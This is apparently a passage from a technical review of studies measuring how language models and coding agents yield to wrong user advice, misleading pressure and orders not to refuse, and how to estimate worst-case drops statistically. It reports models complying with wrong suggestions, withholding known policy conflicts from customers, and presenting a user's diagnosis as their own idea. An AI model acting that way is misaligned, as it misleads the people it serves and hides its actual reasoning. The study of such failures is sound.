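where $b(v)$ is the share of originally failed tasks that the agent solves with the advice. The difference between the two measures can be large, as the results on Terminal-Bench show. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

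| Model | Solved originally | Lost | Gained | Relative drop | Solved-only drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 30 | 2 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61 | 25 | 4 | 34.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 17 | 2 | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60 | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 14 | 9 | 9.1% | 25.5% |

(The percentages for GPT-5.5 and Claude fit a total of 81 tasks rather than the stated 89.)

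Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost almost the same share of the tasks they had solved without the advice, although Claude looks far more robust by the relative drop. Claude's relative drop is small because it also solved nine tasks that it had failed without the advice. Over all six benchmarks, the mean solved-only drop is 18.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 20.3% for Claude, 24.8% for GPT-5.5, 29.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 32.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Claude no longer has the lowest mean.

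The solved-only drop still includes tasks that an agent first solved by luck, because the agents ran at temperature 1, where a second attempt at the same task can turn out differently. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 123 of 200 tasks without advice and 126 with it. Its solved-only drop is still 6.5%, because the measure counts the eight tasks it lost but not the eleven it gained. Two runs without advice could easily produce the same pattern, since losses and gains between identical runs are equal on average.

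The same reasoning applies to Claude on Terminal-Bench. If bad advice never helps, Claude's nine gains came from random variation, and a second run without advice would also have failed about nine tasks that the first run solved. The advice would then explain only about five of the 14 losses, which is the net loss that the ordinary relative drop measures. If the advice sometimes prompted useful exploration, it would explain more of both the gains and the losses. Repeated runs without advice could distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report none.

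### Compliance and failure

Wu and colleagues used a language model to mark in the run records where the agent complied or disagreed with the user. Compliance and disagreement were both rare without the added suggestions, except on τ²-bench, and much more common with them. Disagreement occurred mostly in successful runs, and compliance almost entirely in failed ones.

The compliance rates for each model and benchmark appear only in charts, without the underlying numbers. The charts show a link between compliance and failure, but they are too imprecise to compare the five models' mean compliance with their largest drops. If compliance occurs almost only in failed runs, though, the compliance rate can't be much higher than the failure rate. On SWE-bench Verified, that would make it at most about 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

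Difficult tasks could make an agent more likely both to accept advice and to fail, so the link between the two does not show that compliance always causes failure. A further experiment on SWE-bench Verified tested this by ordering agents to follow the suggestions exactly.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong suggestion | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Wrong suggestion | 68.8% | 70.8% |
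| Wrong suggestion and an order to follow it | 50.2% | 60.6% |

The order lowered both scores considerably, so compliance does cause failures. But the agents still solved more than half of the tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the agents running tests and correcting their mistakes. Some agents may also have disobeyed the order, and some suggestions may have been harmless, because the generator was told to make its best attempt if it could not find advice that would make the code fail the tests.

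These results show that a drop in score is a poor measure of compliance when agents can recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.4 points under ordinary bad advice. If every agent that complied went on to fail, and compliance were unrelated to the original outcome, a compliance rate of 10.9% would explain the loss. If agents that complied voluntarily recovered as often as those ordered to comply, the rate would have to be 31%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates are 9.2% and 41%. Because 41% exceeds the limit of about 29%, its voluntary compliance probably ended in failure more often than compliance under orders. That would make sense if agents mainly accept suggestions on tasks where they cannot recognize the error.

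The compliance labels also miss some cases. In one SWE-bench task, the user wrongly blamed a bug in Django, a web framework, on the way its login forms cleaned usernames. Gemini 3.5 Flash later described this diagnosis as its own initial idea. Claims of this kind, which present the user's suggestion as the agent's own, more than doubled under bad advice in the two models that Wu and colleagues checked. An agent that does this follows the suggestion without explicitly agreeing with the user. The published prompt for the judge may cause further omissions, because it defines compliance but omits it from the labels listed in the required output format.

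On τ²-bench, the agents often recognized a problem without telling the customer. In 92.1% of runs on average, they noted in their reasoning a flaw in the suggestion or a conflict with company policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to tell the customer about the problem in 23.0% of these runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33.8%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30.8%.

More open disagreement did not by itself improve the results. Wu and colleagues also tested a pedantic customer, who gave up the wrong idea only after a full explanation. The share of unspoken disagreement fell for all three models, to 14.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but together they failed 13 more tasks out of 834 than with the ordinary customer. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that insistent users make the drops worse, though a difference of 1.6 percentage points is small enough to be chance.

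Some harmful compliance does not affect benchmark scores. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes coding agents that keep modifying code when no change is warranted. Each edit may look plausible, and most coding benchmarks do not reward an agent for leaving the code alone.

An average over instructions can hide large differences even when the instructions are legitimate. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined whether coding agents followed 2,053 instructions that developers placed in files for them. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but most instructions were either always followed or never followed, so few had a compliance rate near the mean.

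### Warnings about bad advice

Wu and colleagues tested two warnings in the agents' system instructions, which apply to a whole task. One was a general warning that users may propose solutions that do not address the real problem. The other was a specific warning that quoted the wrong suggestion and included an instruction to ignore it.

The general warning reduced the mean and largest drops by about half. Across the four benchmarks in this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean relative drop fell from 23.7% to 10.0%, and its largest from 46.7% to 18.3%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the mean fell from 23.1% to 11.5%, and the largest from 37.2% to 20.1%. The improvement varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the warning did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 68.6% with it and 68.8% without it.

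The specific warning eliminated nearly all of the drops for these two models, and compliance almost disappeared. The wrong suggestion was still in the prompt, so this is good evidence that its content caused the losses, not the extra text alone. However, no real user could give such a warning, and it also gives the model useful information. The generator had seen the correct answer, so knowing that its suggestion is wrong rules out one line of thought. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.3% on Humanity's Last Exam with the specific warning, compared with 46.8% on the original questions. The tests included no correct suggestions, so they do not show whether agents with a general warning would start rejecting good advice.

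### Wrong instructions for repairing code

In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) used a different design, in which the bad advice was an instruction and the model had no tools. They gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with a problem description. In one condition, an instruction identified the real bug. In another, a confidently worded instruction placed the bug in a different part of the program and explained what to change there. Each model returned a revised program, which the experimenters ran on test cases.

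| Model | Solved with the correct instruction | Solved with the wrong instruction | Share of solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | 40.1% |

The last column gives the share of problems solved with the correct instruction that the model failed with the wrong one. The losses are far too large and consistent to be chance, but they overstate the harm of wrong advice because they include the lost benefit of correct advice. A third condition, with no instruction, is a better baseline, but Jaiswal and colleagues show its scores only in a chart. They state in the caption that wrong instructions were worse than none for the three open models, but they make no such claim there for GPT-5.3 Codex or Claude Sonnet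 4.6.

In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan for the task. They found that a poor plan lowered performance more than having no plan.

Jaiswal and colleagues call the failures under wrong instructions "blind obedience", but they infer obedience from the failed tests without measuring whether the model edited the part of the program that the instruction identified as faulty. A model could ignore the instruction and still miss the real bug. Their figures therefore measure drops in performance, and only the separate labels in XYEval measure compliance.

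They also argue that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. When asked whether the wrong instructions identified the real bug, the same models overwhelmingly answered no. This test contained no correct instructions, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly. Including correct instructions would show whether the models can tell the two apart. The models also had to return code and could not object, so they could resist only by repairing something else.

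In a longer version of the experiment, the models received up to five more wrong instructions for programs they had already made worse, along with examples of failed tests. Most of these programs remained broken, and five further attempts without bad advice rarely repaired them. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the damage is often irreversible, because the models had repaired more programs when they started from the original faulty code. But the two groups contained different problems, and those in the damaged group were probably harder, since a model had already failed to solve them through several rounds. Comparing recovery from both starting points on the same problems would separate the effect of the damage from that of difficulty.

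## Experiments with different forms of misleading pressure

A user can push the same wrong answer in many ways, such as stating it flatly, claiming expertise or citing what colleagues think. A model might resist claims of expertise and still give way to plain assertions, just as model B in the earlier example complied often under only one of five variants. A mean over the forms of pressure may therefore rank models incorrectly by their worst result. It would rank them correctly if susceptibility to pressure were a single trait, because the model that yielded most to one form would then also yield most to the others.

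### Five forms of the same wrong answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, published rates whose means and maxima can be compared. They tested five models that reason about images, using 462 questions about analogue clocks, pathology images, competition mathematics with figures, and photographs from a test of stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure, which left between 214 and 308 questions per model. They then asked each question again with one added sentence that asserted a wrong answer. The sentence stated the answer plainly ("The answer is X"), presented it as a belief or a strong conviction, or supported it with a claim of expertise or a claim that everyone the user had consulted agreed.

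The table shows how often each model's final answer moved to the asserted one.

| Model | Statement | Belief | Conviction | Authority | Consensus | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 66.8% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9% | 30.3% | 17.9% | 51.0% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 40.1% | 60.4% |
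| Grok 4.2 | 52.7% | 28.7% | 24.7% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 12.3% | 9.7% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 17.0% | 30.8% |
| Mean of models | 57.9% | 30.2% | 24.0% | 45.1% | 39.8% | 39.4% | 58.3% |

The plain statement was the most effective form for every model except Mistral-Small-4. This may be because models treat a bare "The answer is X" at the end of a question as given information rather than as an opinion.

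Mistral-Small-4 has the highest mean, but GPT-5.4-Mini has the highest single rate, by 10 points (about 2.5 standard errors). The other three models are in the same order on both measures, so the rank correlation between mean and largest rate is 0.9.

The agreement disappears when the rates are converted into lost points. The models had originally been right and the asserted answer was always wrong, so each rate is close to $a(v)$, the share of right answers lost. Multiplying the rate by the model's original accuracy gives its approximate performance drop, if the model still misses the questions it originally missed.

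| Model | Original accuracy | Mean drop (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 46.3% | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 25.2 | 38.0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 65.1% | 24.0 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.9% | 23.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.8% | 11.4 | 20.6 |

Four of the five models have mean drops between 24 and 28 points, too close to rank with confidence, but their largest drops range from 32 to 43 points. The rank correlation between mean and largest drop is only 0.1. The mean is still enough to identify Gemini 3 Flash as the most robust of the five.

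The rates do suggest a shared component. Gemini 3 Flash yielded least under all five forms, and Mistral-Small-4 yielded most under four of them. Across the five models, the correlation between two forms averages 0.79 and is lowest, at 0.40, between statement and conviction. Much of the correlation comes from Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral-Small-4, and the ranking of the other three models changes from form to form.

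The timing of the pressure also matters. Islam and colleagues repeated the test with the same sentences, but sent them after the model had answered. Grok 4.2's mean rate fell from 36.9% to 10.8%, and its rate under authority fell from 39.3% to 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%, and its rate under conviction rose from 14.4% to 42.1%. A mean over the five forms sent with the question would have been a poor guide to how either model behaves when a user objects to its answer.

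### Orderings that survive paraphrase

This experiment tested each form of pressure with only one sentence, so a high rate could be due to the wording of that sentence rather than the form. Islam and colleagues therefore wrote three more versions of each and tested all twenty sentences on a smaller set of questions, putting the pressure and the question in one message.

| Form | Original wording | Three paraphrases | Mean |
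|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 62.5% | 47.3%, 68.3%, 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Authority | 47.9% | 52.1%, 47.9%, 36.4% | 46.1% |
| Consensus | 43.1% | 25.5%, 35.9%, 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Conviction | 26.1% | 33.9%, 35.6%, 35.3% | 32.7% |
| Belief | 32.5% | 25.0%, 24.6%, 29.2% | 27.8% |

On average, statement still has a higher rate than authority, and both have higher rates than consensus, belief and conviction. Consensus still has a higher rate than belief. Conviction had the lowest rate in the original wording, but all three of its paraphrases had higher rates, and it can no longer be distinguished from consensus or belief.

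Small changes in wording had sizeable effects within the same form of pressure. "It's X" changed 47.3% of answers, while "The correct answer is X" changed 68.3%. An evaluator who tests each form with only one sentence could therefore be off by ten percentage points or more in estimating how often that form changes answers.

In the same experiment, the standard deviation of the rates on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, was 2.26 between questions, 1.43 between models, 0.94 between forms and 0.45 between wordings of one form. As in the earlier case of a common susceptibility, differences between forms change a ranking of models by the mean only if particular models are unusually weak against particular forms. This analysis has no separate term for such weaknesses.

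Another result suggests that a plain statement works partly through a different mechanism from the other four forms. For three models, Islam and colleagues took questions on which the model had switched to a wrong answer under all five forms, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it answer again with the user's sentence still present. The model returned to the right answer in 62% to 67% of cases under the other four forms, but in only 40% under a plain statement. Each form had about 50 cases.

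### Correlations between forms of pressure

A larger set of models would give a better test of the one-trait view. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. After a correct answer, the model received one of seven messages, including a rebuke from a senior expert, a report that other doctors disagreed, a consultant's recommendation to change the answer, and doubts about the quality of the image. In the form they call mimicry, the message asked the model to look again at a particular wrong option. They counted any change of answer as sycophancy.

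The published correlations between susceptibility to different forms of pressure range from −0.51 (mimicry and authority) to 0.80 (warnings about the consequences of an error and doubts about the image). The average over all 21 pairs is 0.35. Based on these figures, susceptibility looks like several traits rather than one.

Weak correlations make the mean a poor predictor because each form then contributes mostly information about itself. Suppose that every pair of forms has the same correlation $\rho$ and that rates vary equally between models under every form. The correlation between a model's mean over $K$ forms and its rate under a further, untested form is

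$$r = \rho\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

With seven forms and $\rho = 0.35$, this gives 0.53, so the mean accounts for about 28% of the variation between models under the new form. Negative correlations are worse, because a model's resistance to one form offsets its weakness to another in the average.

However, the published correlations do not match the rates that Xu and colleagues list for the 16 models. All 21 correlations calculated from those rates are positive, ranging from 0.45 to 0.95 with an average of 0.74, close to the 0.79 for the five models above. The correlation between mimicry and authority is 0.45, while the published value is −0.51. Some of the printed averages do not match the listed rates either. For example, the mimicry rates average 51.5%, but the table gives 54.4%. The published correlations may therefore come from a different set of models. With $\rho = 0.74$, the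 formula gives 0.84, and the mean accounts for about 70% of the variation under a new form.

Neither set of correlations is precise. With 16 unrelated models, the measured correlation would fall beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty even if the true correlation were zero. Some of these models are also related, since three belong to the Qwen family and three to the Gemma family.

The high correlations may partly reflect models that change their answers regardless of what the message says. A model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time. MedDR, a medical model, changed between 74.3% and 76.1% of its answers under each of the seven forms of pressure. A neutral request to answer again would show how many of these changes are due to deference, but Xu and colleagues report no such control. Without the four medical models, the correlation between mimicry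 and authority falls to 0.29.

Across the 16 models, the mean and maximum of each model's listed rates have a correlation of 0.75. In 23 of the 120 pairs of models, the one with the lower mean has the higher maximum. For example, LLaVA-Med has a mean of 64.4% and a maximum of 68.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a mean of 45.0% but changed 76.2% of its answers under authority.

The evidence on moral verdicts gives less support for using the mean. Huang and Zhang found that how models ranked under opposing opinions was unrelated to how they ranked under plain challenges. The shared component may therefore be weaker for moral judgments than for questions with a right answer, or it may depend on whether the user proposes an alternative.

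### Wrong answers written by another model

The largest drop also depends on whether an evaluator thinks of the most damaging form. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems, each with and without a reasoning mode. After the problem came a wrong opinion in one of three forms:

- a wrong number that matched a typical human error;
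- the same number with a flawed justification that the researchers had written;
- a wrong answer with its justification, copied from a model that had failed the problem.

Average accuracy fell by 11% relative to accuracy without a hint when the hint was the bare number, 7% when it was the researchers' justification and 34% when it was the copied answer. The mean drop is 17%, about half the largest drop. An evaluator who had tested only the first two forms would have reported a mean drop of 9% and a maximum of 11%.

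Unlike the other hints, the copied answers are written in a model's style, which may make the argument more persuasive to other models, as Avena and colleagues suggest. The wrong answer itself may also differ, because it comes from a model's mistake instead of a typical human one. Avena and colleagues took it from the best-performing model that had failed the problem, so it was probably an error that other models were likely to make anyway. Giving models the copied number without its justification would separate these two explanations.

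Avena and colleagues found that some models that did well without hints, notably DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were among the most vulnerable to copied answers. They name Gemini 3 Flash as the most robust, but show the losses of individual models only in charts. The hints draw on the fallacies in their set of only 20 counterintuitive problems, so small differences between models or between the two weaker hints may be due to chance. The 34% loss is an average over 16 configurations, all of which lost accuracy.

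A reasoning mode did not clearly protect the model here, although it had improved accuracy on the counterintuitive problems without hints. A complete but flawed solution may be harder to reject than a bare assertion, because the model has to find the error.

### Pressure and the kind of task

In the experiment with images, the subject of the question affected the rate of yielding even more than the form of pressure did. When the pressure and the question were in one message, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 14% to 60% across the five forms of pressure. Across the four datasets, it ranged from 0.9% on the stereotype questions to 72% on the pathology images.

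*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compares different forms of misleading pressure. Eight models, with reasoning switched off, answered 200 questions and then faced three rounds of pushback. Of the 13 pressure conditions, one was plain repetition, eight added a fallacious argument such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four added an emotional framing. Two other models labelled every reply, and the main measure is the share of conversations in which the last reply endorsed the user's answer but the first did not.

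| Kind of question | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

To compare the factors, Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts when a reply endorses the user's answer. They measured its fit by McFadden's $R^2$, which is zero when the predictors add nothing and approaches one as predictions become perfect. The full model reached 0.523. Leaving out the kind of task lowered the fit by 0.485, leaving out the identity of the language model by 0.139, and leaving out the type of pressure by only 0.009.

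The last figure does not necessarily contradict the large differences between forms that Islam and colleagues found, because the two experiments varied different things. Islam and colleagues changed the assertion itself. Every condition in the later study contained the same confident pushback, and any fallacy or emotional appeal came before it. Extra arguments may therefore matter little once a user insists on an answer, while the way the user asserts it still matters. The later study's statistical model also grouped the 13 conditions into three classes, so it could not detect differences among the eight fallacies.

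A small average effect can also hide a large effect under specific conditions. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 85% to 30% when the user's mood changed from joy to despair between two messages. The rate was 72% at the same point in conversations where the user was in despair throughout.

Differences between models depended strongly on the kind of question. On contested policies, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, the most robust model in the probability study and in the single-message test with images, endorsed 99.5% of personal choices and asserted the user's value for an unknowable quantity in 35.6% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 never asserted such a value. Differences in a single general tendency to yield can't easily explain these results.

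More reasoning can eliminate a model's yielding on one kind of question without eliminating it on another. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort. On the harder logic puzzles, the endorsement rate fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6-Luna, though some of Claude's replies on the largest puzzles are missing because they exceeded the length limit. On personal choices, Claude's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's hardly changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%.

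When models yielded to the user on hard puzzles, they often lost no accuracy. Yang and colleagues used each model's first answers in the other conditions to separate puzzles it solved reliably from puzzles it could not solve. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 11 of 310 conversations about puzzles they could solve, and in 114 of 321 about puzzles they could not. Over nine tenths of these concessions replaced one wrong answer with another. The models thus complied in 20% of conversations about these puzzles but lost only 3.5% of the answers they could reach.

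### Orders not to refuse

Pressure can also take the form of an order. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models 291 tasks in which the right response was often to say that a question had no answer, ask for clarification or point out an error. One condition combined a threat, such as being shut down, with an order not to respond in that way. Another kept the order but replaced the threat with a harmless message. The table shows the performance drop in percentage points.

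| Model | Threat and order | Harmless message and order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.2 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.0 | 3.4 |

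A threat without the order had almost no effect on any model, so the order caused most of the damage. The same eight models had the largest drops whether or not the order came with a threat, which suggests a common susceptibility to such orders. Among those eight, however, the correlation between the two drops was only −0.2, although eight models are too few to estimate it well. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 21 points more with the threat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11 more without it.

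Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 1.3 points overall, and Kumar classes it as immune, but it lost 20.2 points on the tasks that called for a clarifying question. Those tasks make up 11% of the score, so the drop had little effect on the overall result.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy dropped from 100% to 15.7% on unanswerable questions but did not fall on answerable ones. This supports a narrower reading than Kumar's description of the losses as a collapse of the models' ability to think clearly. The model was ordered not to refuse, and the grader counted a failure to refuse as an error. It is debatable whether obeying was a mistake, as it is with the customer in XYEval who asks for a cancellation.

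The study has a single author, and its significance tests treat repeated answers to the same task as independent. Each model gave 873 answers per condition, three for each of 291 tasks. Answers to the same task tended to agree, so the 873 carry about as much information as 300 to 420 independent answers. The largest drops are far too big for this to matter, but Gemma 3 27B's 5.5-point drop could be due to chance. A separate analysis of whether the models were scheming is much weaker, though the accuracy figures do not depend on it. Its two classifiers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, and only one usable record came from GPT-5.4.

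### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These experiments use different definitions of yielding, which can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. On each question, a user then pushes a wrong answer that the model had not given. Of the 60 right answers, 15 change to the user's answer and 6 to another wrong one. Of the 40 wrong answers, 16 change to the user's answer and 4 become right.

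| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the user's answer among originally right answers | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Any changed answer among originally right answers | 21 of 60 | 35% |
| Switches to the user's answer among all questions | 31 of 100 | 31% |
| Relative drop | 17 of 60 | 28% |
| Performance drop | 60 − 43 | 17 points |

Islam and colleagues report the share of originally right answers that switch to the user's answer, while Xu and colleagues count any change. Yang and colleagues also include in their rate questions the model originally missed and questions with no right answer. Avena and colleagues report a relative drop, and Kumar reports a drop in points. Converting one figure into another requires the outcome of each question before and after the pressure, which an average does not provide.

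The choice of questions also affects the rates. Xu and colleagues built their benchmark from questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer, so their rates overstate how often models yield on ordinary medical questions. Like Xu and colleagues, Islam and colleagues took questions from PathVQA, a collection about pathology images. But they used only its yes-or-no questions, where any change of answer is a switch to the user's answer, while Xu and colleagues offered four options.

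Studies can also use the same name for different forms of pressure. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, "authority" means that the user claims expertise and names a wrong answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it means that a consultant doubts the model's answer without naming another, and the message also reminds the model to rely on the medical evidence.

The measured rate of giving in to the user can depend on the judge, even when the definition is fixed. Islam and colleagues had three models judge whether GPT-5.4-Mini's reasoning had given in. Two judges put the rate at about 42%, and the third put it at 70%. The third judge was stricter than the others towards Mistral-Small-4 but more lenient towards Claude Sonnet 4.6, so correcting for its general strictness would not make its rates match theirs. Islam and colleagues used the third judge only to settle disagreements,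 and their final labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

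## Estimating the worst case from a limited number of tests

Evaluators estimate the largest drop in score from a limited number of variants and questions, so the estimate can be too small or too large. An evaluator who tests too few variants may miss the most damaging one and underestimate the drop. If each variant is scored on too few questions, some scores will be low by chance, and using the lowest one exaggerates the drop. On a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other.

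### Missing a damaging variant

Suppose that a share $p$ of a large variant set belongs to some damaging kind, and that the evaluator draws $n$ variants at random. Each draw misses the kind with probability $1-p$, so the probability of drawing at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To have a 95% chance of finding a kind of input that makes up 1% of the set, the evaluator needs 299 draws. If the kind makes up 5% of the set, 59 draws are enough. With 20 draws, the evaluator has a 64% chance of finding a kind that makes up 5% of the set and an 18% chance of finding one that makes up 1%.

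If an evaluator tests $n$ variants drawn at random and none does serious damage, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than about $3/n$ of the full set would. That is 3% after 100 variants and 1% after 300. The bound does not apply to hand-picked variants.

### Exaggerating the lowest score

Now suppose that 20 variants all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that the evaluator scores each on its own 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

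$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 4 \text{ points}.$$

The lowest of 20 independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below their mean. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 variants and each measured score has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest score will on average be about $1.87 \times 4 \approx 7.5$ points too low, or 72.5%. The same selection bias makes the highest score too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

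Any bias in the lowest measured score makes the model's worst case look worse than it is. The lowest measured score cannot exceed the measured score of the truly worst variant, so on average it cannot exceed that variant's true score. The bias is small when one variant is much worse than the rest. If one variant has a true accuracy of 50% and nineteen others have 80%, the 50% variant will almost always score lowest, so luck has little effect on which variant is selected.

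Evaluators usually run every variant on the same questions, which reduces the bias. An unusually hard batch of questions lowers all the scores together and does not affect which is lowest. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results on one question under two variants. Only a part of the error with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ then differs between variants, and the bias becomes

$$1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

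The bias is 5.3 points when $\rho = 0.5$, 3.7 when $\rho = 0.75$, and 2.4 when $\rho = 0.9$. Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score, the share of variance that lies within questions, is roughly $1-\rho$. Most of the open models they tested scored near 0.5, so a bias of about 5 points would be realistic for those models in a test of this size.

Error shared by all variants still affects the lowest score, but it is as likely to raise that score as to lower it. The shared error cancels out in the performance drop if the original score comes from the same questions.

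How much this bias matters depends on what the evaluator claims. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its lowest score on 100 fixed questions is accurate for those questions. The bias appears when the evaluator expects the same drop on other questions.

The next table shows three ways to divide a budget of 6,000 answers. The values in the last column hold if each variant is tested on separate questions and has a true accuracy of 80%.

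| Variants | Questions per variant | Chance of including a 5% kind | Chance of including a 1% kind | Bias of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 40% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 300 | 64% | 18% | 4.3 points |
| 60 | 100 | 95% | 45% | 9.3 points |

### Separating selection from scoring

Sample splitting, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure tail drops, also removes this bias. The evaluator divides the questions at random into two halves, finds the lowest-scoring variant on one half and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Twenty equally harmless variants would then give 80% on average. Each score is less precise because it uses only half the questions. With 100 questions, the standard error rises from 4 points on the full set to 5.7 on a half. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for selection bias in randomized experiments,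 notes that swapping the halves recovers some of the lost efficiency. As with the tail drops, noise can still lead the evaluator to select the wrong variant, so the result understates the worst case on average.

Developers who pick the best of several instructions face the same problem in reverse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on a small set of items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This fits the expectation that sixteen times as many items should cut the noise to a quarter. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

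Resampling (the bootstrap) estimates the bias without setting questions aside:

1. Draw a new set of questions from the old one at random, with replacement.
2. Find the variant with the lowest score on this resample.
3. Subtract its score on the resample from its score on the full set.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and add the average difference to the lowest score originally observed.

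For 20 equally good variants, resampling removes only about 70% of the bias, because the observed scores are already more spread out than the true ones. Smaller resamples reduce the problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applied a resampling correction to the top-scoring systems on 14 benchmarks and checked it by splitting each benchmark in half at random 200 times. On SWE-bench Verified, where each half had 250 tasks, the correction drew 143 tasks at a time and cut the winner's mean error from 1.96 to 0.18 points.

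Pairing reduces the noise itself. If the evaluator runs the original and the variant on the same $N$ questions, and the variant loses a share $l$ of them and gains a share $g$, the standard error of the drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{l+g-(l-g)^2}{N}}.$$

With 12 losses and 4 gains among 100 questions, the drop is 8 points and its standard error is 3.9. Two separate sets of 100 questions with the same scores, 80% and 72%, would give a standard error of 6.0. Pairing does not correct for having picked the largest of several drops. A drop of two standard errors is fair evidence that a variant chosen in advance lowers accuracy, but for the largest of 20 drops the usual correction raises the threshold to about three.

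A low quantile or a tail mean depends less on a single unlucky score than the minimum does. For the 20 equal variants above, the bias falls from 7.5 points for the lowest score to 4.9 for the mean of the lowest five. The bias of these summaries also levels off as the variant set grows. With 1,000 equal variants, the lowest score would be about 13 points too low, while the mean of the lowest tenth would still be only about 7 points too low. However, these summaries give less weight to a single disastrous variant, so they suit an evaluator who cares more about unlucky users than about attackers.

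An evaluator who needs both many variants and accurate scores can test in two stages. Suppose 300 variants each get 20 questions, and ordinary variants have a true accuracy of 80% while a few damaging ones have 40%. Keeping every variant with 12 or fewer right answers retains 98% of the damaging ones and about ten of the ordinary ones. Retesting these on 300 new questions each takes roughly 3,000 more answers and shows which ones are damaging. The first stage uses 6,000 answers, as in the table, but has a 95% chance of including at least one variant of a kind that makes up 1% of all variants.

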